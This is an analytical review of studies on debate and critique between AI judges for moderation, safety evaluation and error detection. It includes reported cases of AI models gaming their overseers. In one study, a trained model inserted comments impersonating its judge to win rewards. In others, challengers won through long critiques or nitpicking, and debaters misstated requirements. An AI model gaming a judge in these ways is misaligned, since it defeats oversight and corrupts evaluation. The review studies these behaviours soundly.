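The evidence for the second condition is weaker than the table suggests. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. Both conditions also failed in the two pairs that gained nothing, so the five pairs cannot show which condition mattered. According to the forum post's more sceptical account, the successful judges were probably accepting a better classifier's answers without scrutiny. With Qwen3.5-122B as the challenger, the 35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the challenger was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some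 of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, since a good challenger errs mostly on hard ones. Measuring the judge's recall on the same problems without the challenger would have shown how much.

If the judge only inherits the challenger's verdict, an operator could use the challenger as the judge. Elasky and colleagues came close to testing this when they used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge on code. Deciding alone, it scored 0.801, against 0.661 for the 35B judge. A critique raised the two judges to 0.847 and 0.846. One call to the larger model therefore gave most of the benefit, and the critique added about 5 points. Researchers studying how to supervise untrusted AI systems have a reason to keep a weaker judge that they trust, but a moderation service that trusts both models has less reason to.

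The critique's apparent benefit also depended on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. When they removed these instructions, the 35B judge's unaided score rose from 0.661 to 0.746, while its score with a critique stayed at 0.847. This cut the critique's apparent benefit from 18.5 points to 10.1. With the instructions, the judge had sometimes invented a bug in correct code and overruled a proposer and challenger who rightly agreed. But the gpt-oss judge did worse without them, partly because it more often returned verdicts that the program couldn't read.

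Calling the proposer's model twice does not replace a critique. On code, a second independent proposer defending its own answer left the 35B judge's score about the same and lowered Qwen3-4B's by almost 6 points. But none of the baselines gave the unaided judge several votes, so it is still unknown how a critique compares with repeated judging.

### How often must the challenger be right?

The two conditions fit into one rule. Suppose that on a set of cases the judge is right 75% of the time alone, 90% after a correct critique and 50% after a wrong one. If the challenger is right with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy with critiques is

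0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 0.4*q*.

This exceeds 0.75 only when the challenger is right more than 62.5% of the time (*q* > 0.625). Let *c* be the judge's accuracy alone, *a* its accuracy after a correct critique and *b* its accuracy after a wrong one. In general, if *a* is larger than *b*, the critique helps when *q* exceeds (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

A judge that copies every critique has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the rule becomes *q* > *c*, which means the challenger must be more accurate than the judge. A judge that checks critiques well can gain from a considerably less accurate challenger. If the judge in the example is still right 70% of the time after a wrong critique, the threshold falls from 62.5% to 25%. No challenger can help a judge that is right no more often after a correct critique than it is alone.

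Elasky and colleagues do not define the recall they report, but if the values of 0.875 and 0.466 are accuracies, the judge's unaided accuracy of 78% on code puts the threshold for the larger Qwen pair at roughly 77%. The challenger was right on 89% of the code problems, which is above that threshold.

All four numbers must come from the same kind of case. Near a decision boundary, the judge alone is right less often, so there are fewer correct verdicts for the challenger to overturn and the threshold tends to fall. The challenger will also be wrong more often there. To apply the rule, an operator therefore needs labelled cases from near the boundary, because a sample of ordinary traffic could easily give the wrong answer.

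The judge's gain also depends on the kind of mistake the challenger makes. On code and puzzles, the free challenger more often agreed with a wrong answer (7% to 20% of all cases, depending on the pair) than objected to a correct one (1% to 11%). When it did object wrongly, it could persist. In one puzzle, it misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and repeated the claim after the proposer had quoted the row back.

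### What rebuttals add

Almost all of the gain came from the first critique. On the three successful pairs for code and puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found no significant difference in macro-F1 between one critique and a full debate, and the two formats gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. On mathematics, one critique scored higher than a full debate for both Qwen pairs. One critique was also cheaper. With the Gemini models, a verdict cost about $0.06 from the judge alone, $0.13 with one critique and $0.49 with a full debate, excluding the cost of the answer.

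These results suggest that a review of a provisional label can stop after one objection. A reply would be worth adding if the first critique was wrong and the judge couldn't see why, but in these experiments that seldom changed a verdict.

### When the task itself is unclear

These results come from tasks deliberately chosen to have one right answer. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the judge accepted 30% of the answers that failed the tests when it saw only the answer, and 90% after a debate. Elasky and colleagues traced the rise to unclear instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for a series covering the days between two dates, "inclusive". For 1 to 10 January that means ten days, but only a series of nine could pass the test. Both debaters produced ten and the judge accepted, so all of them counted as wrong.

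An automated review, run on several models, found 552 tasks whose instructions had two or more reasonable readings. On such a task, a challenger can argue truthfully against almost any answer. The same is true of ambiguous moderation cases, so the gains on code and puzzles are better evidence that a challenger helps with subtle errors than that it helps with unclear rules. When a rule is unclear, the challenger's probability of being "right" depends on which reading the reference label happens to follow.

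### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter format, where one debater defends a true statement and the other a false one. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Both debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The table shows the share who chose the true statement, for people and for models given no instruction about what to believe.

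| Judge | Before | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

People clearly improved on a poor start after debate, but their final accuracy may not have been better than chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which gives a rough 95% interval of 47% to 68% for the final figure. A separate group who heard from one consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that group started ten points higher and so had less room to improve. People who were more confident after debate were right more often, with 74% accuracy among those at 75 or above on a 100-point scale.

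Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training, while the people didn't. This fits the rule about the better classifier, though that rule doesn't fully apply when the judge always hears one right and one wrong argument. The outcome then depends on whether the judge can tell which is right. Gemma-3-4B, the weakest model in the table, fell to chance accuracy.

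The team also gave models a false general belief in their instructions, to imitate a prejudiced judge. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement in 20.2% of these cases, up from 3.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to respond authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

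Adding judges improved accuracy more for people than for models. When small groups of people voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Going from three to seven model judges brought no reliable gain. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their answers, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels of different models with different personas, judges gave up right answers less often (18.7%) than they corrected wrong ones (25.8%), but Carro and colleagues can't say whether the models or the personas were responsible.

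A judge can still improve on what the debaters would decide by themselves. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compared two-round contract debates with and without a model as judge. Accuracy was higher with the judge in all three setups, each of which used one model throughout. This result supports adding a judge to a debate, but it doesn't show whether the debaters improve on a judge working alone.

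### Biases that an exchange can amplify

A critique can also sway a judge for bad reasons. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that pick the better of two answers. It measured how often a verdict stayed the same after a change that should make no difference, such as swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, or adding a claim that most people prefer one. It also tested whether asking the judge to reason first changed its verdict. A challenger who was encouraged to disagree read the judge's first verdict, and the judge could then revise it.

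Consistency fell after the first exchange for every pair of models and mostly stayed lower. When DeepSeek-V3 filled both roles, 82% of its verdicts on MT-Bench stayed the same when the order was changed before debate, compared with 72% after one exchange and 72% after three. The size of the drop depended heavily on the challenger. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, consistency fell from 77% to 75% when Llama-3.3-70B was the challenger, but to 59% when DeepSeek-V3 was.

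Ma and colleagues interpret this as amplified bias. But their measure counts every changed verdict, and a challenger that tends to disagree will also cause random changes in close decisions. Running the identical debate twice would show how much of the drop is noise. The measure also doesn't include accuracy, and the models are old. Still, an operator should worry if a label depends on the order of the material.

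Some designs did better. A "meta-judge", which reads several independent verdicts before deciding, stayed within about 2 points of a single judge. Replacing the challenger with a model altered to ignore the order of answers raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency from 79% when it judged alone to 83% after three exchanges. The quality of the challenger therefore seems to matter more than the number of exchanges.

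### A challenger under training pressure

The case for a challenger is strongest when the model being judged is learning to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics, with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a challenger, the model learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in almost all its answers by 60% of the way through training. The judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. When the same model was also trained as a challenger, and rewarded more whenever the judge rejected the answer, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but accuracy no longer collapsed as training continued.

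The benefit depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without this limit, the challenger won nearly every case by writing long critiques, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Instructing the challenger to confirm correct answers had no lasting effect, because the reward favoured objections and the challenger learned to nitpick. A rebuttal by the proposer did not help the normal judge, but it did help after Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words.

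They also trained a challenger using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. This may be because the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict, or because its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

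## Does debate catch violations that are hard to detect?

Whether debate catches subtle violations depends on which items the system sends to debate, as well as on how well the agents argue. A system that sends only flagged or uncertain items would skip the message about the user's kidneys, which scored 0.04.

### Flagged items and passed items

A debate that reviews only flagged items can remove flags but not add them, so it cannot raise recall. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are violations. Its filter has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 800 violations and 990 harmless items, for a precision of about 45%. The platform then runs a debate on each of the 1,790 flagged items. If the debates clear half of the false alarms and wrongly clear 5% of the violations, 760 violations and 495 harmless items stay flagged. Precision rises to about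 61%, and recall falls to 0.76.

The other 200 violations are among the 98,210 items that the filter passed, or about one in every 490. Suppose debate would catch 60% of these violations and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless items. Debating all the passed items would find 120 more violations and raise 980 false alarms, using about 491,000 model calls at five per debate. A selection rule could reduce the number of calls. If it picked out 5,000 passed items containing 80 of the missed violations, debate with the same error rates would find 48 of them and raise 49 false alarms, using 25,000 calls.

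According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), the detection stage usually favours throughput and recall, while the review stage favours precision. The gain in precision can be much smaller than in the invented example. In *Aetheria* (2025), a debate system for text and images, a second round raised precision from 0.820 to 0.828, whereas halving the false alarms would have raised it to about 0.90. A third round lowered recall to 0.866. The paper suggests that too much scrutiny may lead to over-refusal, but over-refusal would raise recall.

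The systems described below judged every item in datasets with a high proportion of violations. The results can show whether debate can identify a subtle violation in an item it is given, but not how many such violations it would find among the items a live service has let through.

### Hate that neither the text nor the image shows alone

A picture and a caption can each look harmless but be hateful together. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a data set of 5,569 image-and-text posts and a debate system, ARCADE, to classify them. The test set has 1,178 posts, of which 462 are hateful. Each post has separate labels for the text, the image and the combination. In "easy" posts, the combination is hateful exactly when at least one part is. In "normal" posts, one part looks hateful but the other makes the whole harmless, as when a caption condemns the meme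 above it. In "hard" posts, either both parts look harmless and the whole is hateful, or both parts look hateful and the whole is harmless.

ARCADE's challenger is a "prosecutor" that presumes guilt, and its defender presumes innocence. The prosecutor first scans the post for open signs of hate. If it finds any, it states its case once, the defender replies once, and the judge decides. If it finds none, it then searches for metaphors, stereotypes and cultural references. If this search also finds nothing, the system passes the post without debate. Otherwise, the two sides argue for three rounds before the judge decides. By the published algorithm, the one-round track takes about four model calls and the three-round track about eight.

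The long debate was meant for implicit hate, but the scan sent 60 of the 99 implicitly hateful test posts, those hateful only in combination, to the short track. Of the 250 posts that got the long debate, 197 were harmless. However, the prosecutor didn't dismiss any hateful posts in this test.

The prosecutor and defender always ran on Qwen3-VL-Plus, while the judge ran on one of nine models. The baseline was one call to the judge's model, with the definition of hate speech but without the debate. ARCADE raised accuracy for all nine judges, but recall fell for six of them. The table shows some of the results on this data set (H-VLI) and on the test set of an older public collection, Facebook Hateful Memes (FHM). Sun and colleagues report the recalls. The false-positive rates and separations are calculated from their scores.

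| Data set and judge | Recall: alone → ARCADE | False-positive rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-VLI, GPT-4o | 94% → 86% | 35% → 16% | 1.97 → 2.10 |
| H-VLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% → 86% | 25% → 19% | 2.15 → 1.97 |
| H-VLI, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81% → 83% | 31% → 20% | 1.38 → 1.77 |
| H-VLI, GPT-5-mini | 78% → 95% | 39% → 22% | 1.05 → 2.39 |
| FHM, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 68% → 78% | 29% → 30% | 1.02 → 1.29 |
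| FHM, GPT-5-mini | 66% → 82% | 15% → 28% | 1.45 → 1.52 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, ARCADE mostly cleared false alarms. Accuracy on harmless posts rose from 39% to 77%, but ARCADE missed more hate than GPT-4o did alone. On FHM, GPT-5-mini caught many more hateful memes with ARCADE, but it also flagged nearly twice as many harmless ones, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for flagging. Qwen3-VL-Plus gained recall on FHM with almost no increase in false alarms, which is better evidence that debate can uncover subtle violations.

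The largest gain, for GPT-5-mini on H-VLI, started from a weak baseline. The model alone was right on 12% of the hard posts when asked only whether a post was hateful, but on 49% of the same posts when asked to choose among five kinds of hate and "not hateful". A correct category is also a correct yes-or-no answer, so asking the six-way question without debate would have closed much of the gap to ARCADE's 62%. Sun and colleagues highlight another result with the same problem. ARCADE doubled Qwen-VL-Plus's accuracy on hard posts from 15% to 30% on the yes-or-no question, but lowered it from 44% to 28% on the six-way question.

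Results for the full GPT-5 are even harder to interpret. The model refused to classify 22% of the posts when working alone, compared with 7% inside ARCADE. Sun and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so the two scores cover different posts. Fewer refusals on hateful material are useful, but they aren't the same as better judgement.

There is no separate score for implicit hate. The "hard" group combines it with posts that only look hateful, and a judge can improve on one kind while getting worse on the other. The paper gives examples of both kinds of error. Working alone, GPT-4o flagged a post that condemned a transphobic meme; in the debate, the defender pointed to the condemnation. GPT-4o also read a racist gardening metaphor literally, and the prosecutor explained whom the metaphor was about.

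With Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role and the six-way question, accuracy was 70.6% for a single call, 78.0% when the long track had one round of debate, and 80.0% when it had three. Sending every post through the long debate gave 74.5%, so the short track for open hate improved accuracy more than the extra rounds did. With the older Qwen-VL-Plus in every role, the system scored 62.0%, compared with 61.4% for the model alone, so nearly all of the benefit for that judge came from a stronger model's input. The study had no baseline that used several votes without debate, and most results come from a single run.

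The choice of posts also limits the conclusion. Sun and colleagues used models to generate the captions of the implicit posts, and one of these models, Qwen3-VL-Plus, also argues in every debate. They then discarded posts on which annotators reached no majority or disagreed with the intended label, which raised annotator agreement from 0.59 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The remaining posts are poorly suited to testing how debate handles ambiguous cases, though they are a good test of whether it catches hard-to-detect violations.

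A debate cannot supply knowledge that none of its agents has. In one FHM post, a sexist insult depended on a slang term that the prosecutor did not recognize. The prosecutor found no violation, so the system cleared the post without showing it to the defender or the judge. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a moderator model that consults agents representing different communities, and reports similar errors on stereotypes that require wider social and political knowledge.

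### Unsafe answers, and what a round of debate adds

ARCADE's tests do not show what debate adds to a judge that already has good instructions. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. Its system decides whether a chat model's answer to a harmful request is unsafe. The requests were written or altered to get past the model's safety training, so an answer that looks innocent may still have harmful content.

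The system first passes clear refusals. For each remaining answer, it chooses the five safety questions that matter most and removes irrelevant text. A critic then argues that the answer is unsafe, and a defender offers other readings. They debate these questions for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves. A judge then gives a risk score from 1 to 10, which the system converts to "safe" or "unsafe".

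The test set has 11,100 human-labelled answers from 11 model configurations. Lin and colleagues measure agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. All rows except the first use the small model Qwen3-14B. JailJudge is an earlier system in which several judges vote. Costs are estimates from list prices in July and August 2025.

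| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one call | 0.759 | $0.90 |
| JailJudge | 0.555 | $0.43 |
| No debate and no preparation | 0.520 | $0.06 |
| Preparation, no debate | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| One round | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| Two rounds | 0.714 | $0.36 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 | $0.47 |

The preparation raised kappa by 0.05, and three rounds of debate raised it by another 0.16, mostly in the first round. Because the model and preparation are the same with and without debate, this is stronger evidence that debate helps than ARCADE's comparison with a single plain call. But the gain could still come from the extra computation rather than the arguments. Three rounds use about as much computation as three or four verdicts without debate, and Lin and colleagues did not test a majority vote of those verdicts. JailJudge uses a similar amount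 of computation on votes and scores far lower, but it also uses different instructions.

The debate also beat JailJudge when it used three other small models, and on JailJudge's own data set (0.684 to 0.601). It did not beat a single call to GPT-4o, so its advantage over that judge is its lower price. The labelling may favour GPT-4o slightly, because a second pair of annotators reviewed an answer only when the first annotator's score was far from that of GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model. The second pair did not see the models' scores, but they would not have reviewed a mistake that the first annotator shared with both models.

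Kappa does not show how many violations a judge misses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are unsafe. A judge that misses 100 of them and raises no false alarms has a kappa of 0.74, the same as a judge that misses none but raises 120 false alarms. Lin and colleagues report neither recall nor precision, so the gain could come from fewer missed violations or fewer false alarms. They also do not measure performance on borderline answers separately, although their labels would allow it. Annotators gave a 5 or 6 to answers with mixed signs of harm, which Lin and colleagues describe as the hardest to judge consistently.

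### The policy text or the argument

A violation may also be hard to detect because the rule it breaks is specific. A general safety model may not flag a friendly message about diet that breaks the operator's policy against false health claims. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) retrieves the three policy passages most similar to the answer under review and gives them to the agents. An attacker argues from those passages that the answer is unsafe, and a defender replies, usually for two rounds. A judge then scores the breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 means borderline, and anything lower means safe.

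The most informative test uses answers that three people labelled under the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The table compares systems built on the open model gpt-oss-20B. gpt-oss-safeguard is a related model that takes a policy as input and classifies in one pass. False-positive rates and separations are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Separation |
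|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge with reasoning | 0.719 | 0.786 | 21.0% | 1.60 |
| Vote of several agents | 0.700 | 0.806 | 23.6% | 1.58 |
| JailJudge | 0.894 | 0.907 | 7.3% | 2.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, one pass | 0.899 | 0.901 | 6.9% | 2.77 |
| CourtGuard, one round | 0.857 | 0.957 | 10.9% | 2.95 |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | 0.851 | 0.957 | 11.5% | 2.92 |

CourtGuard caught the most violations. Its recall was about 6 points higher than gpt-oss-safeguard's, and its false-positive rate was 4 points higher. In a stream of 10,000 answers with 100 violations, it would catch about six more violations and raise about 400 more false alarms. CourtGuard also separates violations from other answers somewhat better, so a lower threshold does not fully explain its higher recall, but the table gives no confidence intervals. Suleymanov and colleagues also report the highest "ROC AUC" for CourtGuard,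 at 0.924. That number equals the average of recall and specificity at a single threshold, so it adds no evidence about how well CourtGuard ranks violations above other answers.

Access to the policy probably explains most of the large gap to the first two rows. The people who labelled the answers used the MLCommons policy, which CourtGuard retrieves and gpt-oss-safeguard reads, while the single judge and the voters relied only on their training. On eight other collections, the vote averaged 86% accuracy and CourtGuard 87%. JailJudge is an exception, since it did not have the policy but did about as well as gpt-oss-safeguard.

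Suleymanov and colleagues tried to measure the effect of retrieval directly. The table gives accuracy on three of the collections, again with gpt-oss-20B.

| Policy text available | JailJudge data | WildGuard data | HarmBench data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| MLCommons, two rounds | 84.0% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| MLCommons and OpenAI, one round | 89.3% | 89.7% | 85.2% |
| MLCommons and OpenAI, two rounds | 88.7% | 87.6% | 85.2% |

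Adding OpenAI's usage policies improved accuracy much more than the MLCommons text alone did. A second round of debate did not help, though with Llama-3-70B it helped a little. The paper calls the first row a static baseline, but its appendix describes a mode in which the agents seem to debate without the policy. No row has the policy without debate, so the experiment cannot show what debate adds.

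The closest thing to that missing test is a set of 100 Wikipedia edits, half of them vandalism. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rule on vandalism and changed nothing else. CourtGuard, which uses five calls in a debate, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a model trained to read policies that uses one call, both reached 90% accuracy. The plain gpt-oss-20B reached 86%.

None of these scores separates subtle violations from obvious ones, but an audit of existing labels gives some examples of subtle ones. One answer, labelled safe in its data set, recommended cinnamon and raw egg to regulate blood sugar in diabetes. CourtGuard cited a clause against false information presented as fact. Challengers that quote a rule could find many such cases, but Suleymanov and colleagues selected the examples and do not report how many of CourtGuard's disagreements with the labels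 were errors by CourtGuard.

### Moving the debate to training

All of these systems run a debate for every item they review, so searching the 98,210 passed items for the 200 violations is expensive. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) instead runs its debates once, before the service starts, to produce training data for a small guard model that can then check every item.

The operator supplies a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini lists the ways cases under the rule can vary, chooses one of them and a label, and writes an example with that label that lies close to the boundary. An advocate then defends the label to two judges and never changes its position. One judge is told to flag generously and the other to be strict. If both accept the label within two rounds, the example joins the training set. If not, GPT-5-mini rewrites the example to meet the objections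 and tries again. Mazza and Levi, of the company Plurai, made 1,000 examples for each of four rules and trained small models on them.

Like the ibuprofen case, one debate involved a rule against health advice. The example explained how additives in flu vaccines strengthen the immune response, and its intended label was "no health advice". The generous judge first called the example advice but changed its verdict in the second round because the text didn't recommend any action. The example was then accepted.

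The table shows accuracy on the human-made test sets.

| Model | Repeated messages | Employees' locations | Plan instructions | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 52% | 70% | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the examples | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the examples | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1, one call | 90% | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini, one call | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

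Training improved GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on every rule. The trained model matched or narrowly beat GPT-5-mini, which wrote its training examples, on three rules and beat it by 16 points on health advice. Its 4-point lead over GPT-4.1 on health advice is less certain because it is a difference of eight answers out of 200. The paper reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the guard models' errors are missed violations or false alarms.

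In a separate test, a model trained on examples with checked labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with 58% on unchecked ones and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples. Checking the labels helped, but the test does not show that debate was the right way to do it. Two judges who voted with no advocate and no second round might have rejected most of the same examples. Mazza and Levi analysed 1,350 debates on the plan rule, and in almost 70% of them the judges accepted the label from the start.

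Using a guard model can save calls compared with debating live cases. For the plan rule, each of the 1,350 debates needed one call to write the example and at most six for the debate, for a total of at most 9,450 calls. A system that debates live cases with five calls each reaches that number after 1,890 cases, about as many as the filter in the invented example flags in its 100,000 items. After that, the guard model needs one call per item, which takes little compute. But the operator gets no arguments for a given verdict and has to repeat the process when the rule changes. The guard also learns the boundary that GPT-5-mini's judges agreed on, which may not be where the operator's own reviewers would draw it.

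A guard like this could search the 98,210 passed items. Suppose its 89% accuracy on the health-advice test holds for both violations and harmless items, and its errors are unrelated to the filter's. It would then find 178 of the 200 missed violations and raise about 10,800 false alarms. Both assumptions are rough, because the guard will probably miss some of the same subtle cases as the filter and should raise fewer false alarms on traffic unrelated to health. Even so, most of its flags would be wrong, and an operator would have to review them before acting. A live debate could do that review on the roughly 11,000 items the guard flags, instead of on all 98,210.

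## Does debate find errors in answers and documents?

Errors in answers and documents often allow a decisive check, meaning one observation that settles the verdict, such as a source with a different figure, an input on which a program fails, or two statements that can't both be true. Suppose the assistant tells a user that she may take up to eight ibuprofen tablets a day, but the leaflet in the packet sets a limit of six. Reviewers could argue at length about whether the message is individual advice, but they can settle whether the number is right by reading the leaflet. The challenger's job is to find the check, which the judge can then repeat, usually with much less work. A challenger that finds errors the judge would miss can therefore help even a weaker judge.

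Decisive checks are better at refuting an answer than confirming it, since a general claim can pass a hundred tests and still be disproved by one counterexample. They also require agents to exchange something that can be checked. *SLMJury* reports that its small judges gave up correct verdicts in debate, and attributes this to a bare "right" or "wrong" having little content to examine.

### Flagging an error and finding it

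*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of model responses with labelled mistakes, and found that 12 models of the time had difficulty detecting the mistakes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (October 2025, since revised) tests debate on the 420 ReaLMistake responses written by GPT-4. A third are mathematics problems written to meet a list of requirements, a third are verdicts on whether evidence supports a claim, and a third are judgements on whether a question can be answered. About 62% of the 420 responses contain an error.

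In the competitive version, one agent must argue "error" and the other "no error", and a judge running on the first agent's model decides. In the consensus version, the agents revise their answers towards agreement. The paper proposes a third version, ColMAD, in which the agents still defend opposite answers but are told to help the judge reach the truth. Each agent lists two to four decisive checks, applies them to both sides and quotes the requirements they test. A program marks the quotations that match the text exactly. In ColMAD, the agents debate only when their first answers differ.

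The main score is F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision and equals 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*. Across six pairings of models, competitive debate averaged between 24.9 and 80.2 out of 100, and ColMAD between 79.2 and 86.3. The better single model in each pairing scored about 82. Over ten runs pairing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1-70B, ColMAD beat the better single model by 2.6 or 2.1 points, depending on which model also judged. It also beat repeated voting with the same token budget, a baseline that most debate studies lack.

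However, a system that flagged every response would score about 89, above ColMAD's average for any pairing. The next table shows why this matters on the mathematics task, with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge. The counts are calculated from the published F1 and F2 scores.

| Method | Errors caught (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | Right verdicts (of 140) | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
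| Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 87 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 94 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 112 | 84.7 |
| Vote of the two models | 80 | 30 | 103 | 87.3 |
| Competitive debate | 30 | 4 | 79 | 39.3 |
| Consensus debate | 83 | 29 | 107 | 90.2 |
| ColMAD | 84 | 32 | 105 | 90.5 |

ColMAD had the highest F2 score, but DeepSeek-R1 alone gave more correct verdicts than any form of debate. An operator who can tolerate many false alarms might still prefer ColMAD, which caught 10 more errors than DeepSeek-R1 but raised 17 more false alarms.

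Competitive debate's F2 scores were low partly because its judge seldom answered "error". When GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1-70B about whether questions were answerable, competitive debate caught 32 of 87 errors with 12 false alarms, and ColMAD caught 78 with 42 false alarms. ColMAD's F2 was 42 points higher, but the separation between faulty and sound responses was about 0.4 for both methods, so the difference in F2 came almost entirely from the judge's threshold for answering "error". On the mathematics task in the table, ColMAD separated faulty from sound responses better than competitive debate (1.6 to 1.0), but no better than DeepSeek-R1 alone.

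The paper attributes the failures to "debate hacking". In the transcripts, competitive debaters misstated the requirements and made overconfident claims to win over the judge. Consensus debaters repeated each other's arguments, and the stronger model sometimes gave up a correct verdict to reach agreement. The theoretical explanation treats competitive debate as cheap talk, the game-theory term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. If each debater gains only when the judge picks its side, one possible equilibrium is that the messages carry no information about the right answer. A rational judge then ignores them and is as accurate as it was before the debate.

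This explains how a debate can add nothing, but a debate makes results worse only if the judge believes false claims. The formal ranking, with ColMAD first and competitive debate last, also follows partly from the definitions, which take the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best for the other two. The game changes when a claim can be checked decisively, because anyone who reads a requirement can catch a debater who misquotes it.

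Removing ColMAD's quotation system lowered average F2 by only 0.05 points, although the preceding result makes it look like the most valuable part of the method. Removing the stated confidences and the self-criticism as well lowered it by 0.6 points. The choice of models mattered more. When both debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini, ColMAD scored 80.9, below the 82.2 of a single GPT-4o-mini agent. The paper estimates that a judge who always sided with the correct debater would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. That range is a poor measure of the value of the second model's knowledge, because with only two labels such a judge would remove about 50% of the errors even if the second agent guessed at random.

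Debate can also correctly flag a response as faulty for the wrong reason. With Llama 3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 as debaters, ColMAD flagged 84 of the 87 faulty mathematics problems. But where annotators had recorded that a response broke the required number format, ColMAD identified that mistake only 44% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Someone correcting a response needs to know what the mistake is, but none of the F2 scores measure whether a method identifies it.

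### Several kinds of check on one answer

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain. The paper is mainly about generating new test problems with code, but an appendix compares a debate with a single judge on 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem has one correct candidate and two or three wrong ones. Every agent in both systems ran on GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort.

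Five agents debate the same answer for two to five rounds, with no defender and no separate judge. Each agent uses a different kind of check: formal consistency, whether the theorems used apply, an independent solution, boundary cases, or numerical tests. In every round, each agent must respond to an opposing claim and carry out a new concrete check. An agent can report that the evidence supports the answer, that the evidence refutes it, or that the reasoning is insufficient. The system accepts the answer if at least three agents report support.

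| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every candidate judged correctly (of 58) | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Model calls per candidate | 1 | up to 25 |

With debate, the share of wrong answers caught rose from 82% to 98%, and the share of correct answers rejected fell from 48% to 36%. Both kinds of mistake became less common, so debate did more than move the threshold for rejecting an answer. The separation between correct and wrong answers rose from about 1.0 to 2.4. The baseline was weak, though, with an accuracy of about 73% when rejecting every candidate would have scored 70%.

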